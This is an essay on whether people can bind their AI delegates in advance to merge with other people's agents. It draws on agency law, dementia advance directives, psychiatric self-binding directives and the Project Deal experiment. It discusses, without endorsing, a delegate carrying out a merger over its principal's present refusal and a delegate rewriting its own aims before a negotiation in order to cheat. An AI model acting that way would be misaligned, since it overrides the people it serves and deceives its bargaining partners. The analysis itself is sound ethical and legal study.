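# Advance Consent to Mergers of AI Agents: Powers of Attorney, Advance Directives and Ulysses Contracts as Models

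## What it means for AI agents to merge, and why consent might be given early

Advance consent to a merger of AI agents is permission that a person gives now for her AI agent to combine later, on conditions she has stated, with agents that work for other people. People have long appointed others to sign, sell and choose on their behalf, sometimes years ahead of the decision. Writers on advanced AI have proposed that agents with different aims might do better by becoming one agent than by dealing with one another indefinitely. If the person changes her mind after giving permission but before the merger, no statute seems to settle directly which decision counts, and no one appears to have published a full proposal. The nearest guidance comes from agency law (the law on acting for someone else), medical ethics and the theory of commitment.

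### Delegates that bargain for their owners

An agent's principal is the person it acts for. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol design for agents with different owners, uses the term more broadly, counting teams, organizations and automated systems as principals. An AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for one principal and should be loyal to that person.

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, gives everyday examples in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. In one, a family has a child with asthma, and the family's delegate broadcasts a price for any diesel truck to use their street. The delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then pays or goes round, without anyone making a phone call.

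The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap. It usually isn't, because the parties have to find each other, haggle, write the terms down and check that both sides keep them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do these tasks at very low marginal cost. They add that people have limited time to haggle, whereas an agent is limited by computing power, so it can hold many negotiations at once and keep them open for months. Their example is an agent that starts in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already collapsing these costs. Shahidi and colleagues are more guarded, noting that employers can be flooded with letters when applying for jobs becomes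 easy, and they leave the net effect on welfare open.

A little practical evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees, in under ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then traded with the others on the office messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all, and most participants said they would do it again. One man ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It would be rash to extend the result to large transactions, because these were volunteers, each with $100 of the company's money, trading items such as ping-pong balls and a broken bike. Anthropic also says it does not think people should deploy real agents this way.

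### From trading to merging

In all of these cases, two delegates with separate aims trade one deal at a time. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared trade with merging, which is more drastic. Two companies that want to cooperate can sign contracts with each other, but then they pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they save part of that cost, but the owners then bear what economists call agency cost, because they have to monitor managers and staff who have their own aims.

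Wei Dai thought two AIs could avoid having to monitor each other by merging. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and give it all their information and physical assets. (A utility function scores every possible outcome, and an agent that has one picks whatever it expects to score highest.) Because the new AI would have no private goals to police, each original AI would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one has the agreed aim, whereas trading partners must monitor each other for as long as they trade. Dai also thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He concluded, conditionally, that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge until only one remained.

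A merger produces a single joint agent. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the utility functions of Alice's and Bob's delegates, the joint agent maximizes $wU_A + (1-w)U_B$, where $w$ is Alice's weight, or how much the joint agent counts her interests against his. A small change in $w$ can reverse the outcome. Suppose there are thirteen cakes to divide, and each delegate cares only about how many its own principal gets and values every cake equally. Alice gets all thirteen at $w = 0.51$, and Bob gets them all at $w = 0.49$. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of cakes, so that each extra cake is worth less than the last, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice nine and Bob four, which looks like an ordinary compromise. A person who accepts "a weight of 0.6" could therefore be agreeing to very different outcomes, depending on the shapes of both functions, which she probably doesn't know.

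In Scott Alexander's illustration, which LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes, the weight each AI's goals get in a merger depends on the AIs' relative strength. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with thumbtacks. Both know that the first would win a war 60 percent of the time, so each rewrites itself as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. On this account, a treaty that gave each AI half the universe would do worse, because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best and can present a united front to outsiders.

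A personal delegate's strength would lie mostly in its bargaining skill. In parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic secretly assigned a weaker model to some participants. The stronger model, as seller, got $2.68 more on average for the same item, yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair (4.05 against 4.06, on a scale where 4 is even-handed). If the same thing happened when delegates bargained over weights in a merger, a principal could get too little weight and never notice.

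The AIs Dai describes have their own aims and assets, but a delegate pursues aims and holds assets for someone else, so a merger of delegates needs consent.

### Can real systems do it?

The main doubt is that real AI systems may have no utility function to combine. Today's agents run on large neural networks, and whatever preferences such a network has may be so tangled up with everything else in it that they can't be found and averaged. Defenders of merging reply that it would be enough to isolate the parts of each network that encode its preferences and optimize a new system for a weighted average of their outputs, without writing the functions down. They add that if only some designs allow this, those designs will gain so much from merging that they will push out the others.

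That competitive argument assumes the point in dispute, that a design with separable preferences can be nearly as capable as one without. This may turn out to be true, but for now it is a conjecture about future engineering. Engineers already "merge" models by combining their internal parameters, but there is no good reason to think that this combines two owners' aims in agreed proportions. Separable aims would also make cheating possible, because a delegate could rewrite itself shortly before the negotiation to care more about cake, and then truthfully show its new code.

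For personal delegates, the doubt is less damaging than it looks, because a simpler kind of merger needs no utility functions. Alice and Bob could retire their delegates and appoint one new agent with written instructions to serve them both. But they would lose the saving Dai describes. Nobody can verify once and for all that the agent will follow its instructions, so someone would have to keep monitoring it.

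### Loose forms and deep ones

Delegates can also join forces without any of them disappearing. In Krier's bargaining club, homeowners who face a developer each privately enter the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each homeowner keeps her property and her delegate. Krier also imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents forming such a coalition in a nanosecond when a factory proposes to raise its emissions. Such a coalition relies on shared rules because, as *MPAC* notes of agents with independent owners, nobody has the authority to simply decide when Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree.

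A deep merger removes that difficulty by leaving only one decision-maker. The delegates build a joint successor, hand over what they hold and retire. Dai also described a halfway form for minds that cannot fuse, in which each modifies itself to maximize the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that all of them have done so. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) formally treats the question of whether two agents with one shared utility function count as a single collective agent. The answer hardly matters to Alice, since either way she no longer has a delegate that is loyal to her.

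The forms of merger differ most in how far anyone can undo them. To get out of a coalition, Alice tells her delegate to leave. If her delegate has rewritten its own aims, she can go back to an earlier copy, provided someone kept one. After a full succession, the joint agent holds her assets and may have spent some of them on Bob's projects. It also has whatever her delegate knew about her, including how little she would have settled for. The commit point (the last moment at which anyone can stop a merger without having to undo it) matters a great deal in a deep merger and hardly at all in a loose one. Alice can also lose out gradually as her aims change. Krier, who writes about separate delegates and does not discuss mergers of this kind, wants an agent's alignment to follow its principal as she changes. A joint agent that maximizes a fixed average of two old sets of aims would not do that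 unless its designers built that in.

### What consent requires

In ordinary terms, a patient's consent to a knee operation is valid if she knows roughly what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong, if nobody has forced or tricked her, and if she has capacity, meaning the ability, as law or medicine tests it, to understand and make this particular decision. Her consent must also be to something specific. If she agrees to this operation on this knee, the surgeon may not do whatever else seems like a good idea once she is asleep.

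Permission given in advance raises few problems of capacity and may even help, since a person can choose to decide while she is well. Signing is no less voluntary than with other software terms, though that is a low standard. The problems are mainly with information and the need for a definite object, because when Alice signs, she may not know who the partner will be, what weight she will get or what the joint agent will be able to do.

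Shahidi and colleagues observe that it is fairly easy to instruct an agent to sell a house, because the seller cares mainly about price and speed. Instructing one to buy a house is harder, because the buyer cares about dozens of things and cannot list them all. Choosing a merger partner looks much more like buying. Preferences can be hard to draw out even in an office market, where a short interview evidently failed to reveal that one man did not need a second snowboard.

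The object of consent can also expand. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), consent without a clearly defined scope can pass on indefinitely as agents deal with other agents, until people are involved with parties they never meant to authorize. The paper also holds that consent in such settings cannot be static and is not always individual. Consent to a merger is not individual, because Alice's permission has no effect without Bob's. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, distinguishes between an "any-of" rule, under which one principal's authority is enough for the agents to act, and an "all-of" rule, under which every relevant principal's authority must be present and not revoked. It considers a system that silently falls back to "any-of" unsafe. A merger needs "all-of", so someone has to decide whether a permission that Alice signed three years ago still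 counts as present.

That gap in time makes Alice's consent unusual. The patient can say "stop" at the door of the operating room, but Alice has given a standing authorization, which permits a class of later acts until it lapses or she revokes it. Her delegate may use it on a day when she isn't thinking about mergers.

A contract can be legally binding without this kind of consent. *Anumati* (2026), a formal consent model for AI agents, cites section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which contracts that electronic agents form bind the human principal even if she is unaware of them. (So Anthropic's remark that legal frameworks for AI models transacting on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is a little too strong.) A court might hold Alice to a bargain that her delegate struck overnight, but that would not mean she had consented, in the patient's sense, to her delegate's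 replacement.

### Why anyone would consent early

The obvious reason to consent early is speed. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) puts human decisions at minutes to days and AI agents' responses at milliseconds, so an offer could lapse before Alice has read the notification. This argument is stronger for truck tolls than for mergers. A deep merger is rare and lasting, and a partner who can't wait a day for an answer should make her suspicious. The tireless negotiators that Shahidi and colleagues describe can start months ahead, which leaves time to ask her. Speed matters most for flash coalitions, which are also the easiest to leave.

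A better reason to consent early is that the principal may be unavailable when the decision comes up. Agents run around the clock, while principals sleep, travel and fall ill, and some permanently lose capacity. Suppose a delegate manages the savings of a woman with advanced dementia, and a merger with her siblings' delegates would cut the cost of her care. If the delegate did nothing, she would keep paying the higher cost. Whatever she wrote beforehand may be her last competent statement on the subject.

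Bob, the other party to the merger, may well ask for Alice's permission in advance and ask that she not be able to withdraw it. Before a deep merger, his delegate has to reveal what Bob wants and prepare to hand over what he owns. If Alice can still refuse at that stage, she can learn Bob's position, walk away and come back asking for a higher weight. Dai's saving depends on a deal that stays settled once both sides have checked it. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suspected that an AI that humans can shut down or change could not merge with one that isn't under the same kind of control.

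If Alice consents early because a merger may have to happen quickly or in her absence, the permission only has to exist when her delegate needs it, and she could keep the right to cancel it at any time. A partner who wants assurance is asking for a permission that still holds if she changes her mind. That is much more to give, and it mainly benefits the partner, though Alice may get a better weight in return.

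People already have instruments for deciding ahead, which differ mainly in whether the person can object later and whether the objection counts. With a power of attorney, a principal authorizes another person to act for her, and she can ordinarily still watch, object and take the authority back. With an advance directive, a patient leaves instructions for decisions others will make when she no longer can, so she is usually not competent to contradict them later. A Ulysses contract is named after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Psychiatric patients who sign one ask their doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. Alice's permission could resemble any of these, since at the time of the merger she may be asleep, may have lost capacity years ago, or may be awake, aware of the terms and refusing.

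## The case for letting the earlier decision bind

Suppose the merger is due tonight, and Alice, who agreed to it two years ago, is awake, knows the terms and says no. One view is that her delegate should go ahead because she already decided, and at a better moment than this one. An argument for this view can start with Homer's story of Ulysses. The enchantress Circe warns Ulysses that nobody who stops for the Sirens gets home. If he begs his crew to untie him from the mast, she says, they must tie him with more rope.

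When Ulysses begs to be released, his crew have two conflicting orders from him, and they obey the earlier one. It is hard to say that they wrong him, because he gave that order freely, knew he would want to take it back, and told them beforehand to ignore him when he did. The song also gives him no reason to think the beach is safe.

### Blocking one's own later choice

The philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a person binds herself when she decides something now to make it likelier that she will carry out another decision later, and her decision must set something in motion in the outside world. Handing the car keys to a friend before the party is binding in this sense, while a New Year's resolution is not. Alice therefore binds herself if she instructs her delegate to disregard a refusal, provided the delegate will really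 do it, but not if she only resolves to keep her nerve on the night.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked why people want such arrangements. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves competing for control. As a boy he admired an Antarctic explorer and tried to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. The cold boy who woke in the night cursed the warm boy who had taken the blanket away and resolved to put it back, but at the next bedtime the warm boy made the decision again.

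In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) defines the problem of self-command more exactly. It arises when a person would make a future choice now if she could, and would choose differently from how she knows she will choose when the time comes. Most planning isn't like this. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer tries to guess what she will want in winter and plans for that. A traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television, because she knows she will want to watch the late movie, is trying to stop herself from acting on that later wish. She acts freely, since nobody else imposed the limit and it serves her own aim. Schelling adds that full freedom must include the freedom to bind oneself, because a person who can't commit herself can't get others to rely on her.

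He also says that bystanders tend to side with the earlier self when someone is half asleep, drunk, wildly elated, infatuated, enraged, panicking or unable to stop working on a puzzle. If a friend asks us to keep him from driving home drunk, we feel that our duty is to the sober friend who asked, because he is the one we will have to explain ourselves to tomorrow.

It's less clear why the earlier person should be the real one. Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and makes arrangements against the other, which cares only about the present episode, and that this is a reason to treat the planner as authentic. Schelling was less sure because of a scene in a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith comes to sear the wound with a hot iron. Until the iron touches him, Ahab understands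 exactly what is happening and what will follow if they leave the wound alone, and he begs them to stop. Later he shows no sign of a grievance.

Schelling first thought Ahab's case was easy. Then he noticed that he was judging it while in no pain, so the man about to be burned had no say. Ahab's gratitude proves little, just as my thanking you for hurting someone else to save my life wouldn't show that you did right. Schelling concluded that he had no way of weighing an hour of agony against a life and was simply taking sides. A defender of binding can accept this and reply that somebody has to take sides, and that Alice, while she is calm, has a better claim to choose the side than her delegate does.

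The law complicates this because, as Schelling observed, it lets people bind themselves to others but not to themselves. In the United States in 1982, a guest at a weight-loss farm couldn't give the management power to hold her once she asked to leave, yet a recruit couldn't walk out of the army, because the army had its own interest in the contract. A promise needs a recipient, who can release the person who made it, so someone who promises herself that she will stop smoking can release herself. Schelling, following the legal philosopher Charles Fried, called this kind of promise a vow.

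Alice's instruction to her own delegate is close to a vow, while her agreement with Bob is a contract. A court that held her to the agreement because Bob had relied on it would be protecting Bob, and would do so even if she were sane when she refused. His need for assurance is therefore a separate ground for holding her to her word. The Ulysses argument has to show that going ahead with the merger is loyal to Alice.

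### Dworkin and Margo

Unlike Ulysses, who gets his judgment back once the ship has passed the island, the woman with advanced dementia whose delegate manages her savings will not recover hers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up this sort of case in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using a real Alzheimer's patient, Margo, whom a medical student had described. Margo said she was enjoying her mystery novel, though her place in it jumped around from day to day, and the student thought her one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin then supposed that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo had signed a document asking for no treatment of any other life-threatening illness if she became demented, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

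Dworkin begins by distinguishing two kinds of interest. A person has experiential interests in whatever she enjoys for how it feels, such as good food or a walk in the woods. She has critical interests in whatever she thinks makes her life a good one, such as being close to her children or doing work that matters. Critical interests do not depend on feeling. If a man has devoted his life to a family firm and it collapses while he is in a coma, something he cared about has gone badly, although he will never feel the loss.

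Dworkin thinks we respect people's choices because making them allows a person to shape her life by her own character and convictions, whether or not she does it well. He rejects the view that we do so because people know best what is good for them, since we also let people smoke when we and they both know they will regret it. Shaping a life this way takes a general ability to act from a reasonably settled sense of who one is. Margo, as he describes her, no longer has that ability, so although her wishes still matter to anyone who wants to be kind to her, she isn't exercising autonomy when she expresses them.

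Dworkin concludes that Margo has made no new decision that could cancel the old one, so the old one stands. He calls this precedent autonomy, the claim that a person's earlier competent choices keep their authority over her later life. He also argues that her critical interests survive even though she has forgotten them, so a doctor who asks what would be best for Margo has to consider whether her life as a whole goes as she wanted, as well as whether she enjoys her days. Dworkin admits that people might find it unbearable to let her die, but he thinks that if they treat her for that reason, they should accept that they are overriding her autonomy. Critics answer that someone like Margo may still be able to value things, which is a reason to follow her present wishes.

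Dworkin's reasoning is stronger for the woman with dementia than for Alice. Suppose the woman wrote, while well, that her delegate could merge with her siblings' delegates if this would leave more for her disabled son, and that she now gets upset whenever anyone mentions her brother. On Dworkin's view the permission still stands, because her wish to provide for her son is a very clear critical interest. The reasoning is weaker for details such as the choice of a weight of 0.6 over 0.55, which is unlikely to express anyone's character.

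The answer is different for Alice, who is competent when she refuses tonight. Dworkin considered a case almost exactly like hers. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one in a moment of weakness, and who then does ask. Dworkin thought respect for the man's autonomy did not require doctors to ignore the plea, because a person who still has the capacity to decide can change his mind, even after trying to bind himself. By this reasoning, the document would prevail only if the plea came from something like delirium.

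### How patients bind themselves

In psychiatry, people sign Ulysses contracts, now more often called self-binding directives. The typical signer has bipolar disorder and knows from past episodes that when she becomes manic she will refuse treatment and do things she will regret. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke et al., 2022) quotes one user, interviewed in Germany, whose colleagues had once tried and failed to get him committed. He "really destroyed a lot of things" and often wished afterwards that they had succeeded.

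A patient can write an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone, but a self-binding one is a joint document that she and a member of her treatment team both sign. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann et al., 2023) describes the steps set out in Dutch law. The patient must be at least sixteen, and an independent physician must confirm that she has capacity. She writes the directive with the professional who treats her, describing the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the treatment she wants, its maximum duration and the conditions for ending it.

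The trigger, the stated condition that brings an advance permission into effect, is usually an early warning sign. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports a Dutch psychologist's account of a patient who had asked for immediate admission and a named medicine if she developed manic symptoms or cut down her tablets. The directive is meant to allow early action. Ordinary law lets doctors intervene when someone has become dangerous, and another patient said that she never becomes that ill, so without the directive nobody could admit her in time.

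A patient can't revoke the directive in the situation for which she wrote it. She signs because she expects to refuse treatment during an episode. If that refusal cancelled the directive, it would work only when she agreed to treatment, and then she wouldn't need it. She can still rewrite or cancel it once she is well, and Scholten and colleagues say it would be impermissible to override a refusal by someone who still has capacity. The hardest merger cases will depend on that limit.

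The Netherlands has had these provisions since 2008 and revised them in 2020, yet very few patients have completed a directive, and doctors seldom provide compulsory care based on one. Van Melle and colleagues heard that many professionals knew little or nothing about the directives, and that others thought they were too much work. One patient who had just learned of them was shocked that they had existed for so long. Activating a directive also takes too long. A prosecutor has to petition a judge, and Scholten and colleagues report that the authorization can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in a few days. In one case, the three-day target was missed even though everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once.

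Berghmans and van der Zanden had warned about this in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), arguing that too many detailed rules would threaten the empowerment self-binding was meant to bring. Nauta and Meynen, in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025), welcomed the aim of the 2020 act, which lets doctors use compulsion to restore a patient's autonomy, but found that the act had mostly added paperwork. Dutch officials have since drafted a bill to remedy this, under which a judge could use a shortened procedure and carers could give temporary compulsory care while waiting for the ruling (Internetconsultatie.nl, *Memorie van toelichting*).

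This history matters to anyone who wants binding permissions for mergers. Each of the safeguards is reasonable, but together they can delay the intervention until it is too late. Weaker safeguards carry a risk of misuse. A German professional told Potthoff and colleagues that a relative might produce the directive during a family conflict and declare that it was time to apply it. German interviewees wanted more than one psychiatrist to judge whether the patient had lost capacity. Van Melle and colleagues describe a compromise that some of them had proposed earlier. The treating psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and rule within 24 hours.

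### What people who might sign think

The best numbers come from Britain. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it and met the criteria. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that 719 of them (77 percent) thought it a good idea for a person's care plan to hold even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 120 were undecided and 90 were against. (Van Melle and colleagues give 69 percent for this survey, but the published counts yield 77.)

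The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations. Of these, 463 supported self-binding, and 411 of those gave the same main reason, that their thinking is distorted when they are unwell. Many described a definite switch, including one who wrote that she wants to die when ill but not when well, and that it would be unfair for her illness to overrule the plan. The respondents had good grounds for their views, since 62 percent of all 565 had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained. Detention was more common among supporters (36 percent) than among those who rejected the idea (25 percent), so experience of compulsion did not obviously turn people against self-binding.

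Sixty-five people rejected self-binding in writing. About half (33) had practical worries, such as the plan going out of date or not fitting the next episode. Twenty-six thought their thinking when unwell was still valid, and 26 objected that overruling them would violate their rights or their self-respect; some gave both reasons. One said that "even when I'm mad, I'm still a human" with a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic and got important things done while manic, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. Someone else feared what a controlling family might do with a permanent commitment.

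The response rate was only about 5.6 percent, counting carers as well as patients, and people with strong views about advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. I would therefore trust the reasons people gave more than the percentages.

The interviews give a similar picture, with similar limits. Potthoff and colleagues asked 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers about an arrangement that German law does not provide for, and most saw more benefit than risk. Users and relatives tended to regard early admission as help, but were more wary of forced medication. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands who had real experience of such an arrangement, though only seven were patients. Hardly any raised philosophers' objections, such as the impossibility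 of changing one's mind, and the researchers took this as a sign that the objections do not apply in practice. That conclusion seems hasty, because people who have chosen to sign such a document have presumably already come to terms with those objections.

The Dutch interviews show, regardless of the sample, that a directive can work without force. Doctors can show it to the patient and remind her what she wanted, and sometimes she then accepts treatment. Alice's delegate could start by doing the same.

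### Which refusals would be a siren song?

The argument for binding applies to Alice only if she expected to refuse and wanted to be overruled. If she ticked a box two years ago allowing suitable mergers, her permission is more like a guess at what she would want when an offer came. If she now refuses a merger, she is correcting that guess, and she never asked her delegate to hold her to it. To bind herself, she would need a separate clause naming the kinds of refusal she wants her delegate to ignore.

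Panic is the clearest candidate for letting the earlier decision bind. A notice wakes a woman at three in the morning with the news that her AI delegate will retire in ten minutes and hand everything to a successor. She has known this for two years and the terms haven't changed, but it suddenly feels real and she presses stop. She is like the novice parachutist in one of Schelling's examples, who agrees beforehand that the instructor must push him out if he can't make himself jump.

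Manipulation is even closer to the Sirens' song in Homer, because someone directs it at her. In Krier's bargaining club, where homeowners negotiate as one, the developer gains if a member drops out. On the last evening, his agent could send Alice a false story that her neighbours are cheating her, too late for her to check it. Her delegate would protect her from fraud by ignoring a refusal based on that story. But if she refused because the developer had openly made her a better offer, she would be acting on something true, and her refusal would be an ordinary change of mind.

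A quarrel is similar. If Bob is her brother and he insulted her at dinner, she may want nothing to do with him until the weekend. Anger is on Schelling's list because it lets one concern crowd out everything else for a while. Lasting estrangement is different, because a person can have good reasons not to want her affairs handled by an agent that also serves someone she no longer trusts.

The other ordinary changes of mind come from new facts or new aims. Schelling imagines someone who arranges to forfeit money if she smokes, then learns that she is terminally ill or that a harmless tobacco exists. Alice might find out that Bob has handed control of his delegate to his employer, or realize that her agreed weight would give her almost nothing. She might have had a child since she signed. A refusal like this doesn't fade overnight, and she can give her reasons. Elster's test supports the same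 distinction, because a woman who writes to Bob, explains herself and looks for another partner is planning ahead, while Ulysses on the mast wants only to get to the beach.

A waiting period can settle many of these cases without anyone having to judge Alice's state of mind. Schelling noted that legal systems guard against rash decisions mainly by making people wait and then sign again, so a passing mood isn't enough. If Alice's refusal stopped the merger for good only when she repeated it two days later, most refusals made in panic or after a quarrel would no longer block it, though Bob would have a short wait.

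Even so, Alice's differences from the psychiatric patients weaken the argument. They have been through the episode before, and one told van Melle and colleagues that she could describe what she wanted more precisely each time she fell ill. Alice has never refused a merger. Ulysses had never heard the Sirens either, but Circe told him what happened to those who stopped. Nobody yet has a record of principals who refused at the last minute and were later glad, or sorry, that their agents went ahead. The Dutch directive also has a time limit, after which the patient decides for herself again. It is therefore a fair model for holding Alice to a coalition for six months, but a poor one for a deep merger, which may leave her no separate delegate to go back to.

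The argument also assumes that Alice was thinking clearly when she signed. She may have signed in the excitement of a product demonstration, and Schelling warned that the wrong self might act first and bind the other. He raised the idea of contracts that people would have to ratify three times at set intervals. The objection he took most seriously was that people might not choose freely. Once a person can give up the right to change her mind, employers, courts and spouses can ask her to prove her good faith by doing so. A bank might offer a cheaper mortgage to customers who promise never to withdraw their consent to a merger with its agent, and the people who most needed the money would accept.

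## The case for following the principal's present wishes

The bank in that example would get little help from the ordinary law of agency, under which a person who appoints an agent can nearly always dismiss him. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow but aren't bound by, contains the main American rules. Under these rules, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has told or shown him that she wants him to act that way. By that test, the permission Alice signed two years ago is only evidence of what she wants tonight, and if she is awake and says no, her refusal is much better evidence.

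### Buy no more horses

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was Reporter for the Restatement (in effect, its chief drafter), explains that an agent has to read his instructions in light of what the principal wants when he acts. One of her examples is a menagerie owner's instruction, "Buy no more horses." If a dealer then offers the agent a zebra, the meaning of the instruction depends on why the owner gave it. If her stables were full, she doesn't want a zebra either, but if visitors were bored with horses, she may want one. An agent who knows the reason should follow it, and one who doesn't should ask rather than pick whichever reading earns him a commission.

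Suppose next that the order is a year old and the owner has since sold most of her horses. The agent may guess that she would now welcome a good mare, but she hasn't lifted the order, so he should call her. Alice's delegate has the same problem with the words "you may merge with a suitable partner". Alice may have been thinking of a neighbour with savings like hers. The delegate has to work out what she would call suitable today, and a partner who merely fits the words may not qualify.

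The menagerie owner can also use the order to take authority away. Say she signed a contract letting the agent buy horses for her for five years, and in the second year she tells him to stop. She may owe him compensation for breaking the contract, but he can no longer buy horses in her name. The American Law Institute states that revocation ends an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, as soon as he has notice of it. Under this rule, Ulysses' sailors would have had to untie him when he ordered it if they had been ordinary agents. For this reason DeMott regards agency as a weak means of binding oneself.

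### When authority ends, and who has to know

Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, an agent's authority ends when the principal revokes it, dies or loses the capacity to contract, unless the agent has an interest of his own in the subject, such as a lender who may sell the borrower's property if she doesn't repay. By default, then, the woman with dementia would have no delegate. Under the American Law Institute's softer rule, her loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only once he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found that she lacks capacity, and she can sign a document beforehand that keeps the authority in force.

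People who deal with the agent in good faith get some protection too. Suppose Alice dismisses her human agent at nine o'clock and he signs an agreement with Bob at ten anyway. If Bob didn't actually know of the dismissal, the Californian statute makes the agreement binding on Alice, or on her heirs if she has died. The Restatement reaches a similar result through apparent authority, which lasts for as long as Bob can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for her. Alice's present wishes therefore govern what her agent may do, but not always what Bob may rely on, so to be safe she has to tell Bob about the dismissal as well.

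### Does agency law reach software?

Strictly, these rules describe a relationship in which one person appoints another person and both agree. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software can't consent to such a relationship. It also isn't deterred by lawsuits or lost pay, the law's main means of keeping human agents honest. They conclude that agency law should guide the governance of AI agents "only by analogy", as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

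Desai and Riedl are partly answering the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who wants society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. They think this could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. When he claimed it, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this.

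If Desai and Riedl are right, Alice can't simply sue her delegate for disloyalty. Her remedies would be against people or companies, and would probably depend on the terms of service, which they expect to disclaim perfect operation. She may still be better off in practice. They point out that a human agent can easily disobey a duty to report something to his principal, whereas developers can leave software very little room to do so. A developer could likewise design the software so that any refusal from Alice stops a merger.

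The analogy also holds up better for revocation than for most of agency law. Penalties work on a human agent because of his human traits, so they don't carry over to software. A principal can revoke because someone else is acting in her name and with her property, which is equally true when the agent is a program. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents in the duty of loyalty, which they find missing from computer science's idea of an agent. Carrying out a merger over the principal's informed refusal would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

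### Margo's critics

Agency law doesn't settle what a woman with dementia is owed if she signed a document that stays in force after she loses capacity. In Margo's case, Dworkin thought the document still bound her doctors. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten the death of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* splits her reply into an epistemic objection, roughly that the earlier person didn't know enough, and a moral one, roughly that the present patient has claims of her own.

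Dresser, a law professor, restated both objections in a later essay, *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). She notes that most people live for years after a diagnosis of dementia and often adapt to a life they once dreaded. Healthy people tend to overestimate how bad illness and injury would be for them. On the moral objection, she argues that patients may have forgotten the values behind their directives and now have other concerns. She wants doctors and families to work out how each option would affect the patient and to reject any that would be painful or distressing.

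Dresser's test concerns the patient's welfare, which isn't quite the same as her wishes. Suppose the joint agent would save money by moving the woman away from a nurse she is fond of. This would count heavily against the merger, whatever she once signed. If the merger only changed who filed her tax returns, she would feel nothing, and the test would give no reason to stop it even if she said no. Her distress when people mention her brother would only be a reason to stop mentioning him. Dresser's argument is also about directives that end lives people are enjoying, and it is much weaker when the stakes are financial.

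The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska gives a stronger argument for listening to what the patient says in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*. She rejects two of Dworkin's premises, that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they no longer have the capacity for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that autonomy in Dworkin's sense combines two abilities, having convictions and knowing how to act on them, and that Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second while leaving the first. A patient in the middle stages may still care deeply about her family while being too confused to act on that concern.

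Jaworska holds that someone who can still value things keeps her authority, and that the person deciding for her should help her act on what she values. Suppose a woman valued independence above everything before her illness and asked not to be kept alive with dementia, but now cares mainly about her children. Dworkin would follow her earlier value, while Jaworska would follow her present one. An AI delegate seems well suited to the role Jaworska describes, since people who can't handle their own affairs need someone or something to help them act on their values.

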